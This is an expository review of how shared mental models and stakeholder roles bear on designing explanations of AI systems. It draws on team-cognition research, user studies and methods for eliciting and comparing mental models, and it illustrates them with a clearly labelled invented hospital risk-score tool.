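# Shared mental models across user roles and the design of AI explanations for several stakeholders

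## Mental models, shared mental models and explanations of AI systems

Explainable AI is research on making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. In *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) trace it to the mid-1970s, when researchers began working on explaining the output of decision support systems. They also read European data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation of sensitive algorithmic decisions about them.

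Different people usually build an AI system, act on its outputs, check it, and live with the resulting decisions. Each has a picture of how the system works, which psychologists call a mental model, and these pictures differ. So anyone who wants to explain the system has to decide whether one explanation can serve all these people or whether each needs their own. The psychology of human teams may help, because researchers in that field have studied since about 1990 how members of an aircrew or a surgical team come to share mental models.

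An invented case shows how far apart the pictures can be. A hospital uses an AI tool that takes a patient's health record and returns a percentage, the chance of a heart attack or stroke within five years. For one patient, a man of 58, it returns 18 percent. (Hospital, tool, patient and number are all made up.)

The developer reads the 18 to mean that about 18 of every hundred past patients with records like this one went on to have a heart attack or stroke. The developer also knows that the tool uses the latest blood pressure on file, even if that reading is two years old. The doctor sees a number above 15, the level at which this hospital recommends medication, and assumes that the tool used this morning's blood pressure reading. The patient takes the 18 as a statement about his own heart and supposes that a test found damage there. The auditor, who never meets the patient, sees the 18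 as one score among thousands and wants to know whether an 18 means the same thing for women as for men.

The doctor and the patient are each wrong about something. What the developer and the auditor know is correct but incomplete, and their knowledge hardly overlaps.

### The basic terms

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to predict what the system will do and to decide how to act. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) takes its definition from Rouse and Morris (1985), who wrote that such models let people describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A faulty model becomes apparent when someone uses it to make a prediction. The doctor in the invented hospital, for example, will expect the score to fall after a good reading this morning, but it won't fall unless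 somebody enters the reading in the record.

An explanation is information meant to help a person understand an AI system or one of its outputs. It is external to the person, on a screen or in a conversation, and may or may not change their mental model.

A shared mental model is the part of several people's mental models that is the same or compatible. People can agree with each other about a system without describing it accurately. For example, if the doctor mistakenly tells the patient that the score reflects this morning's blood pressure, their mental models become more similar because they now share a false belief.

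### What team researchers meant by sharing

The idea of a shared mental model came out of work with military teams. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without talking, and in 1990 they proposed that the members manage this because they understand the situation in compatible ways. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, then set out four kinds of content that a team might hold in common:

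- the equipment, meaning the technology and how it works
- the task, meaning the procedures and actions that the job calls for
- team interaction, meaning who is responsible for what and how the roles fit together
- the team members themselves, with their knowledge and skills

Later researchers mostly fold these into two, knowledge about the task and knowledge about the team.

Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas argue in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, a paper from the mid-1990s, that shared mental models help teams mainly by letting members anticipate one another. People with common knowledge can correctly predict what a teammate will do and need, and can act on those predictions without stopping to discuss them, which matters most when there is no time to talk.

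That mechanism doesn't require everyone to know the same things. Stout and her co-authors give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope is not showing a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it to the officer. Their knowledge is compatible but not identical, and each knows enough about the other's work to provide information when it is needed. Stout and her colleagues acknowledged that much of this was intuition. They wrote that it was hard to say without experiments which knowledge a team must share, and that very few studies had measured shared mental models.

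Related research studies transactive memory, in which group members hold different knowledge and everyone knows who knows what. In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor who doesn't know how the tool fills in a missing cholesterol value, but knows that the developer can explain it, has a little transactive memory and not much of a shared mental model. A designer could aim to build either one with an explanation.

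### The evidence from human teams

Some of the evidence for shared mental models predates the theory. Stout and colleagues describe a 1952 study in which Hemphill and Rush gave B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Crew members who scored better also received better ratings for their performance as crews. Stout and colleagues count this only as indirect support, which seems right because the exam measured whether each person was correct about the others, and people who are all correct will also agree.

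Mathieu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC-based combat flight simulation. Each student separately filled in grids comparing pairs of concepts, for both the task and the team, and a network algorithm measured how closely the partners' grids matched. Pairs whose models of either the task or the team converged more went on to work together better and perform better. Convergence was linked to performance entirely through team process, meaning what the partners did together. This is what we would expect if shared models help by improving coordination. However, the researchers only measured convergence and did not try to produce it.

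A 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies, covering 3,738 teams. It examined team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory. Team cognition had a correlation of .38 with team performance after correction for measurement error, and .33 before it. The correlation was .44 when performance was rated by people and .31 when it was measured objectively, so some of the effect may come from raters who were impressed by smooth teamwork. Team cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6 percent of the variance in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent, leaving more than four fifths unexplained.

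The correlation with performance was .32 for shared mental models alone and .44 for transactive memory. Seven years later, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, nearly doubled the database and found the order reversed, with .39 for shared models, .29 for transactive memory and .35 overall. They suggest that today's specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding. That may be true, but if the old studies kept their old values, a rough calculation puts the average among the added studies near .45 for shared models and near .19 for transactive memory. A change that large could as easily reflect which teams and questionnaires researchers chose. The 2017 paper also gives its total number of teams as 4,943 in the text but lists 7,775 for performance alone in a table, which is a reason not to rely on the second decimal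 of its correlations. This evidence doesn't settle whether it helps teams more to know the same things or to know who knows what.

The newest of these meta-analyses, by Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, again arrives at .35, from 107 studies and 7,778 teams. It is not an independent confirmation, since it builds on the same database. Its value lies in the breakdown by type of team, because the people around an AI system mostly work apart, at different times and with different training (whether they count as a team at all is a further question). The researchers had expected team cognition to matter more in scattered teams, which have fewer other ways to coordinate. They found the reverse:

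| Type of team | Correlation of team cognition with performance | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Members work mostly at the same time | .36 | 70 |
| Members work mostly at different times | .22 | 6 |
| Members share a location | .35 | 62 |
| Members are geographically dispersed | .27 | 3 |
| Members have similar expertise | .36 | 7 |
| Members have different expertise | .29 | 19 |

The gap for expertise is too small to count as a difference by the researchers' test. The gaps for time and place pass that test, but they rest on only six and three results, respectively. So the evidence is thinnest, and the relation apparently weakest, in the teams most like the developer, doctor, patient and auditor.

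The pooled figures are entirely correlational. To be included in these meta-analyses, a study had to report a correlation between a measure of team cognition and an outcome, and a correlation cannot show which came first. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect the influence to run both ways, since people who keep working together come to think alike. A team that performs well for some other reason, such as better people or a better leader, might also develop shared models along the way. In an intervention study, Moreland and colleagues found that teams who trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained individually, and they offered transactive memory as the explanation. But they varied the training rather than transactive memory itself, and joint training changes several things at once. Sharing is quite reliably associated with better performance and probably contributes to it,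 but nobody has established by how much.

### Sharing with an AI and sharing about an AI

Researchers have since applied the theory to AI, where they have used the phrase "shared mental model" for two different problems.

Most work on shared mental models in human-AI teams aims for a person and an AI teammate to hold a model in common, so that each can anticipate the other. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review by Andrews and colleagues, finds it unsettled how the concept changes when some members are AI agents, how and under what conditions such models form, and how to quantify them. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) likewise notes that few empirical studies have tried to measure shared models in such teams, partly because it is hard to say what an AI's "mental model" would be. In *Meaningful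 human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose the looser requirement that humans and AI agents have "mutually compatible representations".

In the invented hospital, by contrast, the developer, the doctor, the patient and the auditor have the mental models, and those models are about the tool. The problem is whether these four people, who may never be in the same room, understand the tool in compatible ways. The tool doesn't need a model of the patient's beliefs. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski et al., 2021) uses the theory to study how AI developers build common ground with other stakeholders. Here, "shared mental model" refers to this understanding between people unless an AI teammate is explicitly mentioned.

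The two problems are easy to confuse because an AI fits into more than one of the four kinds of content. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, puts "How does the AI work?" under equipment and "What is the AI good at?" under knowledge of the team members. For the patient in the invented case, the tool is surely equipment, if it fits any of the four kinds, because he does not coordinate with it. He wants to know what the number means and whether to start taking tablets.

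Some findings about human-AI teams are useful for both problems because they concern only the human's side. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports from earlier work that people with more accurate perceptions of an AI agent tend to get better team performance. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), which describes a debriefing tool for people who play Minecraft with an AI teammate, reports from studies with robots that explanations generally improve people's mental models but also add to their mental effort. This added effort matters with a mixed audience, since a patient may have to read details that only an auditor needs.

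### From teammates to explanations

Merry, Riddle and Warren made the most explicit attempt to join team theory to explanation. They begin by objecting that earlier definitions in computer science require an explanation to be understandable to humans without specifying which humans. For instance, researchers often call a regression model inherently explainable because anyone can look at its formula and coefficients. A statistician can follow these, but a patient who wants to know why his risk is high mostly can't unless a doctor interprets them, so the model is not in itself explainable to him.

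They then argue by analogy. People already treat AI systems as having some agency, at least when they ask one for an explanation, so an AI can be regarded as a member of the clinical team, though moral responsibility stays with the humans. Human teams use interviews, diagrams or card-sorting exercises to find out how a colleague is thinking, which researchers call eliciting a mental model. Getting an explanation from an AI is the same sort of activity. Elicitation always has a purpose and involves particular people, so explanation should too.

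From this, Merry and colleagues define a good explanation as one that accurately expresses the model, is in language the audience understands, and helps to achieve the purpose. An explanation is accurate only if someone can use it to reproduce the model's results, allowing for some extra calculation. "Language" includes charts, formulas and physical objects. They call the purpose, audience and language together the context, and they see no way to judge whether an explanation is good without one. In their example, which is close to the invented hospital, what counts as a good explanation of a cardiovascular risk model depends on whether the audience is the physician, the patient or both.

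The definition depends less on the teammate premise than it seems to. It applies just as well to a professor's lecture (one of their illustrations) or to a printed regression formula, which nobody has to regard as a colleague. This helps with the problem of several human roles, because the patient and the auditor can use purpose, audience and language without thinking of the tool as a teammate. It also means that the evidence from human teams doesn't directly support the definition. Those studies measured people who coordinate with one another, and an explanation from the tool to the patient involves no mutual anticipation.

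Accuracy and suitable language can also conflict. Merry and colleagues accept that for some audiences, the right language may be a simplified description of how the risk factors relate to the outcome. But a patient who has learned that smoking and high blood pressure raise his score could not reproduce the 18 percent from that. Either the description fails the accuracy condition or the condition must be loosened. They say that an explanation can be less precise than the model and still be accurate, but this justifies rounding numbers more easily than it justifies replacing them with prose.

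A harder problem arises when both the doctor and the patient need explanations. The definition gives a way to judge an explanation for each of them, but it has no condition about whether people in different roles end up with mental models that fit together. Two good explanations cannot contradict each other if both are accurate to the same AI model, but they can include different information. The doctor may learn how much each factor contributes, with age far ahead of the rest, while the patient learns which habits to change. The patient then thinks the score is mainly about his diet, the doctor thinks it is mainly about his being 58, and neither explanation has prepared them for the conversation. Merry and colleagues concede a related point when they write that a common metric for explainability may not be possible, since any metric has to depend on the audience, though they think a common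 approach still is.

Merry and colleagues describe one explanation intended for both general practitioners and patients: the colour-coded charts in the New Zealand Primary Care Handbook, which summarise a cardiovascular risk model. A doctor or patient finds the square for a given age, sex, smoking status, diabetes status, blood pressure and cholesterol, and reads off a risk band such as 2.5 to 5 percent. Merry and colleagues propose a study of how well people take up and understand the charts and a trial of whether patients do better, but they report no results from either. The charts show that both roles can be given the same explanation, but not that doctors and patients form compatible mental models from it. A doctor could still read the band as a frequency in a group while the patient reads it as a finding about his own heart.

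The paper also contains a diagram, adapted from earlier work on teams, in which three circles represent three people's mental models. In one version all three circles overlap in the middle, while in the other each pair overlaps but the middle is empty. The invented hospital could well fit the second version. The developer and doctor both know which measurements go into the score, the doctor and patient both know that 15 percent is the threshold for medication, and the developer and patient both know that the record is out of date, because until today the patient hadn't had his blood pressure taken in two years. No single fact about the tool is known to all three, so a common explanation could not just state what they already share. It would have to add something to at least one person's mental model, and probably something different to each.

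## Identifying the roles around a system and what each needs to know

The invented hospital example began with four known people. On a real project, someone has to work out who the audience is, and it is easy to miss people who never use the system.

The simplest way to identify the roles is to trace how information moves through the system. The analyst first decides what counts as the system, usually the model along with its training data, screens and manual. The next step is to ask who built it, who owns it, whose records went into the training data, who enters new data and reads the output, who uses that output to make a decision, who is affected by the decision, and who might later carry out checks. The analyst writes a name or job title beside each question, repeating it wherever it fits, and then records the decision each person has to make, since two people with the same job title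 may face different decisions.

### Six roles

The questions correspond to six roles that Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) set out in *Interpretable to Whom?*. They identified the roles by discussing scenarios and call the result a first draft.

- Creators build the system. Some are owners, who hold the intellectual property, and others are implementers, who do the work.
- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs.
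- Executors make decisions that draw on those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

Every system has creators, operators and executors, and most also have decision-subjects. A system has data-subjects only if it was trained on personal data, and examiners only if someone checks it.

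In the invented hospital, the software company is the owner and the developer is an implementer. The doctor makes decisions, the patient is affected by them, and the auditor examines the tool. The original four people don't fully cover two other roles. One is the operator, a role the doctor shares with the nurse who took this morning's blood pressure and hasn't yet entered it in the record. The other belongs to the thousands of past patients whose records the company used for training, most of whom have probably never heard of the tool.

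Tomsett and colleagues separate explanations of particular outputs from information about the system's internal workings and training data, which they call transparency. Executors mostly need explanations of outputs. Data-subjects don't see any outputs, so only transparency helps them. Creators and examiners need both. Examiners also need explanations to remain available. If the auditor looks into the patient's 18 percent next year, after the company has updated the tool, an explanation from the new version won't help much. The hospital would have to store the original explanation or be able to reproduce it exactly.

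Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor was in the medical scenario and left the question open. The doctor chooses which treatments to offer, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible. But the patient decides whether to accept a treatment, or a parent or legal representative does if the patient cannot. The patient's role affects what the patient should learn. A decision-subject mainly wants to know why somebody else made a decision, perhaps in order to challenge it, whereas an executor wants to make a good one. As a decision-subject, the man of 58 needs to know why the doctor recommends tablets. As an executor, he also needs to know how likely they are to help and how far he can rely on the figure of 18. One way to resolve the question is to identify an executor for each decision. The doctor decides whether to recommend medication and the patient decides whether to take it,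 so both are executors.

One person can hold several roles. Someone who plans a route on a phone is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject. The hospital's doctor is an operator and an executor, and would also be a creator if the company had asked them for medical advice while building the tool.

People's goals can also clash. A lender may not want loan applicants to understand its scoring system too well, in case they game it. In the hospital, the doctor and patient might both like to see a few past patients with similar records and their outcomes. The past patients might object, since an example detailed enough to be convincing may also identify someone. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners could give each role a different level of access, partly to protect personal data and partly to protect their own intellectual property. The second reason deserves some suspicion because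 it lets owners decide how much scrutiny they receive.

### Why a role is not enough

People in the same role can differ widely. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that doctors and patients both count as executors in one scheme and as "consumers" in another, although they probably need different explanations. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 cardiology patients about a real AI tool, and still describe both groups as end users. Suresh and colleagues don't think sorting people from novice to expert works any better, because it puts everyone on a single scale and ignores what they have learned from experience.

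One approach is to describe what a person knows separately from what the person wants. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (the ability to use the tools) or personal (lived experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the surroundings and society in which people use the system. This gives nine categories for describing what a person knows.

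Simpler schemes lack the boxes for personal knowledge. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates patients as low in both domain and technical knowledge. That sounds right for the 58-year-old man, who has never studied cardiology or programming, but it doesn't capture his knowledge of the two-year gap in his blood pressure readings, which the doctor has missed.

As for what people want, Suresh and colleagues identify two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, and seven more immediate objectives:

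- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules
- working out how to act on an output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how one's own data are used
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

None of these objectives belongs to a single role. A patient who notices that the tool has used an old reading is helping to debug it. Each objective involves more specific tasks, and one task can serve several objectives. Judging whether this particular 18 is reliable helps the doctor decide what to recommend, and would help the patient contest the recommendation. Tasks like this, where people with different objectives need the same information, are a good starting point for a common explanation.

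Suresh and colleagues applied their scheme to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people in them. This suggests the vocabulary is broad enough, but it doesn't show whether designers who use the scheme produce better explanations. Using the full scheme is also a lot of work, with nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives to consider for each person. A reasonable compromise is to use the six roles as a checklist for finding people, then note what each of them knows and wants.

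Knowledge matters partly because it changes what people take from the same explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an American university's AI course with 83 online crowd workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. All were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain English. Another just announced each move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the values the program had calculated for the possible moves. These values show which move the program rates highest, but not why. Participants then ranked the robots on how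 understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed and how much confidence they inspired. They also ranked them on how willing they would be to give each robot a second chance.

Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, with no detectable difference in how they ranked it. Crowd workers had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves, while students had about twice the crowd workers' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that displayed numbers. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare announcements, yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. They saw the numbers as evidence of an algorithm and thought they could use them for debugging. Some crowd workers were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One explained that the output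 was impossible to understand and so "deemed it to be intelligent".

Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, and nobody used the explanations to make a real decision. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one came from a university course and the other from a crowdwork site. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about agreement between roles. The invented doctor and patient could both trust the 18 percent, the doctor because it looks like a laboratory result and the patient because he can't follow how anyone would calculate it. They would seem to agree about the tool but have quite different mental models of it.

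### What people in different roles ask for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable AI* that lists of what each role needs have been largely speculative. They interviewed 18 professionals, 16 men and two women, who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. The interviews had seven prepared questions and lasted 23 minutes on average.

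The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They were more interested in the data than in the algorithm's inner workings. They also wanted access to people, such as a trusted engineer or vendor, because the explanations they had received were often too shallow or too technical. One used to sit next to the developer and ask "a lot of dumb questions".

Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. That figure is uncertain, because only three people said outright that they wanted to know how the AI works, but about twice as many gave some version of "yes" when asked whether more knowledge would have helped them in the past.

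Hoffman and colleagues expected different roles to need different explanations, but found that this was true only to a limited extent. End-users and policy analysts may both need to understand edge cases, the unusual inputs on which a system is likely to go wrong. All but two of the interviewees had experience of more than one role. For this reason, Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) called the concept of a stakeholder misleading in an earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*. These findings are encouraging for explanations shared across roles, but the interviewees were highly educated professionals, several of whom could consult an engineer, which the patient in the hospital can't easily do.

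For *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues talked to 71 people across ten private organisations who developed or used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models often reach their users through a supply chain, in which one organisation trains a model, a second adapts it and a third buys the result. "The creator" may therefore be several companies, and the one that deals with the customer may have to ask another where the training data came from.

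Interviewees mentioned design decisions most often (53 percent), followed by the reasoning that led to an output (47 percent), basic explanations of the technology (24 percent) and the technology's limits (22 percent). Developers tended to want technical details for choosing and debugging models, while product managers and designers thought about what to disclose to customers. Every end-user wanted to know who had made the model, and nobody else raised it. Only 2 percent of the sample mentioned this need, which implies that there were just one or two end-users, too few to show much about what end-users need to know.

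Some interviewees who deployed AI systems didn't know what harm the systems could do, so they couldn't ask for information about it. Another interviewee believed that making a system transparent would necessarily make its outputs fair. Balayn and colleagues conclude that what people say they need shouldn't be the only basis for deciding what to disclose, which seems right. The invented doctor would never ask for the date of the blood pressure reading because the doctor doesn't know it could be old.

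The way researchers ask also matters. Only 2 percent of the people whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed brought up confidence scores, which estimate how likely a model's output is to be correct. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) instead gave 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers a list of features and asked which would be most useful for an everyday question to a generative AI system. Confidence, sources and a plain explanation were the top three in every group. The samples differ, but people probably also recognise needs on a list that they wouldn't think of themselves.

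The three groups in this survey gave the features almost the same average importance, between 82 and 84 on a scale of 100. This is limited evidence of agreement, because nearly everybody rated nearly everything as important. The groups differed more on how well current practice reflects their needs. Only 28 percent of end-users said it does so very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. This may be partly because fewer end-users know where to find information about a system. About a third of end-users, compared with three quarters of builders, had heard of model cards, which describe a model's training, performance and limits.

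Smith and colleagues also found that priorities change with the situation. The share of end-users who wanted to know the limits on what the system should be used for rose from 12 percent for the everyday question to 44 percent for one about health. That is a larger difference than the 24 points between end-users and builders over sources on the everyday question. Each group saw a different high-stakes scenario, so the survey can't cleanly separate the effect of role from that of situation, but a designer clearly needs to know the situation as well as the role.

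Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, report a similar effect from six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, developers, patients, carers, students and other staff. On a scale of 10, the minimum transparency that participants would accept rose from about 6.5 for a public information tool to over 7.7 for AI that influences treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do made almost no difference to the ratings. Like the professionals who wanted an engineer they could trust, the Geneva participants valued access to a person. 84 percent called the right to ask a human to review an automated decision essential, more than for any other item, while 68 percent said the same of an explanation of the deciding factors. Because each session had only 20 to 29 volunteers and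 the ratings were pooled across roles, we can't tell from these figures whether patients and developers want the same things.

People may also need information about the others involved. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) describes a doctor who wanted to see the cost of medication beside the AI's output, to judge whether a patient could afford the treatment. Stout and colleagues made a similar point with their fighter pilot and radar officer.

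### The needs around the hospital tool

The table below lists what each person in the invented hospital example needs to know. It has one row per person because the doctor and the patient each hold more than one role.

| Person and role | Decision to be made | Question asked | Existing knowledge | What goes wrong after a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (creator) | Whether to change how the tool handles old readings | When are the scores wrong, and for whom? | How the tool works and what data it uses | Assumes that doctors check the date of each reading, and leaves it off the screen |
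| Nurse (operator) | Whether to enter a new reading before anyone runs the tool | Which entries have to be up to date? | How the clinic takes and records measurements | Enters this morning's reading too late, so the tool uses the old one |
| Doctor (operator and executor) | Whether to recommend medication | Is this 18 based on current data, and how reliable is it so close to 15? | Medicine, the 15 percent threshold and the patient's history | Recommends tablets that a current reading might not have justified |
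| Patient (decision-subject and executor) | Whether to take the tablets | What does 18 percent mean for me, and can I lower it? | His habits, his worries and the two-year gap in his readings | Accepts the tablets because he thinks a test found damage to his heart |
| Past patient (data-subject) | Whether to object to the use of their record | Did the company use my record, and what would deleting it change? | Their own medical history, but perhaps not that the tool exists | Expects deletion to change the tool at once, when it may have no effect until the company retrains the model |
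| Auditor (examiner) | Whether to approve the tool for further use | Does an 18 mean the same for women as for men? | Statistics, the rules and thousands of scores | Approves a tool that is accurate on average but underestimates women's risk |

A team filling in such a table can easily write it for people like themselves. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, reports that all the studies it covers produced explanations for highly technical audiences, without considering how clinicians, patients or regulators would interpret them. The review is limited to one narrow field, but a hospital team with the same habit would fill in the developer's row and possibly the auditor's, and leave out the people the tool affects.

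Treating everyone in a role as alike is a harder mistake to notice, because the role's row in the table looks complete. Rajpura and Meena (2026), in *From Dyad to Triad*, showed videos about an AI-based rehabilitation system to three stroke survivors and three family carers in India, and asked what information would help the patient in each story. One survivor wanted a short report and another wanted the results of every exercise. When a doctor and the machine disagreed about a patient's progress, one trusted the doctor and another trusted the machine's numbers. Two wanted the machine to tell them what they were doing wrong, while the third preferred to hear it from family. Six people are too few to show how common such differences are, but their answers show that one patient's needs don't represent every patient's.

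A doctor also cannot reliably speak for patients. Clinicians who had been treating the participants led these sessions. After the first survivor had said twice that she wanted a small report, one clinician summed up the discussion with "they want full report". The patient's row in the table could be wrong in the same way, so the hospital would have to check it with several patients before designing anything around it.

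## Finding out what each role believes and measuring the overlap

After a team lists the roles around a system, it can only guess what people in each role believe until it elicits their mental models in a form that others can examine. It can then calculate how closely the models agree with each other and with the facts.

The results are comparable only if everyone describes the same thing. In the invented hospital, a researcher could ask the developer, doctor, patient and auditor how the tool gets from the health record to the 18 percent, and what happens next. Where the researcher asks also matters. Merry and colleagues distinguish between eliciting a mental model where the person uses it and eliciting it elsewhere. A doctor in front of the screen might notice that the blood pressure reading has no date beside it, but might not think of that in a meeting room.

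### How the main methods work

An interview usually starts with an open question, such as how the tool arrived at this number, and the interviewer then follows up on anything vague. In teach-back, the person explains the tool as if to a newcomer while the interviewer mostly listens. Both methods can reveal beliefs nobody on the design team has thought of, like the patient's idea that a test found damage to his heart. But Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, warn that interview results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill and that transcripts take a long time to analyse. People may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

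To compare interviews, the researcher breaks each one into short statements. Hoffman and colleagues do this with an expert's three-sentence explanation of cruise control and count ten concepts, seven relations and six complete propositions. One of the propositions is that the control unit calculates the car's speed.

Drawing suits people who find a process hard to put into words. The researcher asks them to sketch what happens between the input and the output, label the parts and then talk through the result. *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations* (Kunkel, 2023) describes interviews with ten regular Netflix users that ended with a drawing of how the service picks films. Some participants thought in technical terms and others in metaphors, including a monster that hands out recommendations with its many arms, but the same five steps appeared to some extent in every account: collect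 data, build a profile of the user, compare it with other profiles or items, generate recommendations and display them. A drawing can still be ambiguous, so the researcher has to ask what the person means by, for example, an arrow from "blood pressure" to "score".

In a card sort, the researcher writes possible steps or facts on cards, and participants arrange them by order, by similarity or by who is responsible. Everyone has the same cards, so the results are easy to compare. But participants mostly arrange ideas the researcher has already had, and a card can suggest something they had never considered.

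In relatedness ratings, participants see two concepts at a time, such as "age" and "score", and rate how closely they are related, perhaps from 1 to 7. They don't have to explain anything, which helps with connections that are hard to articulate, but a high rating doesn't show what the connection is. The number of ratings also grows quickly, because *n* concepts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten concepts need 45 ratings and thirty need 435. Kunkel cites advice to use card sorting instead for more than 25 to 30 concepts.

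In a prediction test, people say what the tool will do in a given case, and the researcher then runs the tool to see who was right. The cases must be ones where different mental models lead to different predictions. Almost everyone would say that a higher blood pressure on file raises the score, so asking about it reveals little. It is more useful to ask what happens if the nurse takes a good reading this morning but doesn't enter it in the record, because the doctor and the developer will give different answers. With three possible answers (rise, fall or no change), someone who guesses will be right a third of the time, and others may be right for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people how confident they are and why they made the prediction.

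What people do is also evidence of what they believe. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can help reveal their mental models, in addition to what they consciously report. The hospital could check its logs to see whether doctors look up the date of a reading before acting on a score. A doctor who never does may believe that the reading is always current, or may just be in a hurry.

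### What each method takes a mental model to be

These methods don't all measure the same thing. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Researchers have traditionally distinguished between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside, but some of the studies also treated a mental model as an analogy, or as a picture of the AI as something like a person. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on any theory of mental models.

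Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, warn that this makes results hard to compare. Suppose the invented patient draws the tool as a little doctor reading his file, yet correctly predicts how each change in his record will affect the score. His mental model would count as good on the prediction test but poor on the drawing.

Hoffman and colleagues cite two real studies with similar results. In one from 2002, people who produced adequate diagrams were no better at predicting. In another from 1984, people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, and suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for this part of a study. A project that compares roles would probably need about that many in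 each role. It should also give every role the same tasks, because a difference between the developer's interview and the patient's card sort could come from the methods alone.

### Two studies that compared groups

*Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems* (Kunkel, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) used a card sort to look for groups of people with similar mental models. The 170 participants, from an online crowd-working site, each chose a familiar system from a list of eight, such as Spotify's weekly playlist or YouTube's video recommendations. They then put as many of 35 cards as they liked into up to seven steps. Sixteen cards described typical actions of a recommender system, such as "Recording my mouse clicks". Twelve described things that are not part of the main process, such as "Employees suggest items to me". Four showed a question mark, and three were blank for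 participants to fill in.

The researchers calculated how different any two participants, *p* and *u*, were:

dissimilarity(*p*, *u*) = 0.7 × *d*(*p*, *u*) + 0.3 × *q*(*p*, *u*)

Here *d* is how far apart the two people placed the cards that both of them used, and *q* is the difference in how many cards they used. The researchers chose the weights because they considered order more important than number. A clustering algorithm then merged the most similar participants step by step, and the best result was three groups:

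- 66 people sorted a few cards by theme, for example putting actions that concern the user together.
- 79 people arranged the cards as a process, from collecting data to presenting recommendations.
- 25 people used nearly all the cards in no clear order, and tended to see the system as more humanlike.

The groups were not sharply separated, scoring only .237 on a standard index of separation that runs from −1 to 1. They also used very different numbers of cards, averaging 8.5, 16.8 and 31.6. Since *q* counts towards the dissimilarity, the algorithm may partly have grouped people by how many cards they moved rather than by what they believed. The third group is especially doubtful, because anyone who uses 32 of the 35 cards has to include most of the false ones. Kunkel and colleagues suspected that some participants hadn't read or fully understood every card.

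The task also favoured people who think of a recommender system as a sequence of steps. Its designers assumed that people think this way, which made it easier for those who do to express themselves. This second group rated the systems as more transparent than the first group did (4.09 against 3.76 out of 5), although the systems came with little explanation. A feeling of understanding is therefore weak evidence of an accurate mental model.

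All 170 participants were users, so the study doesn't show how roles differ. It does suggest that people in one role can hold several distinct mental models. If half the hospital's patients think of the score as a test result and the other half as a doctor's opinion, an average patient model wouldn't describe any of them.

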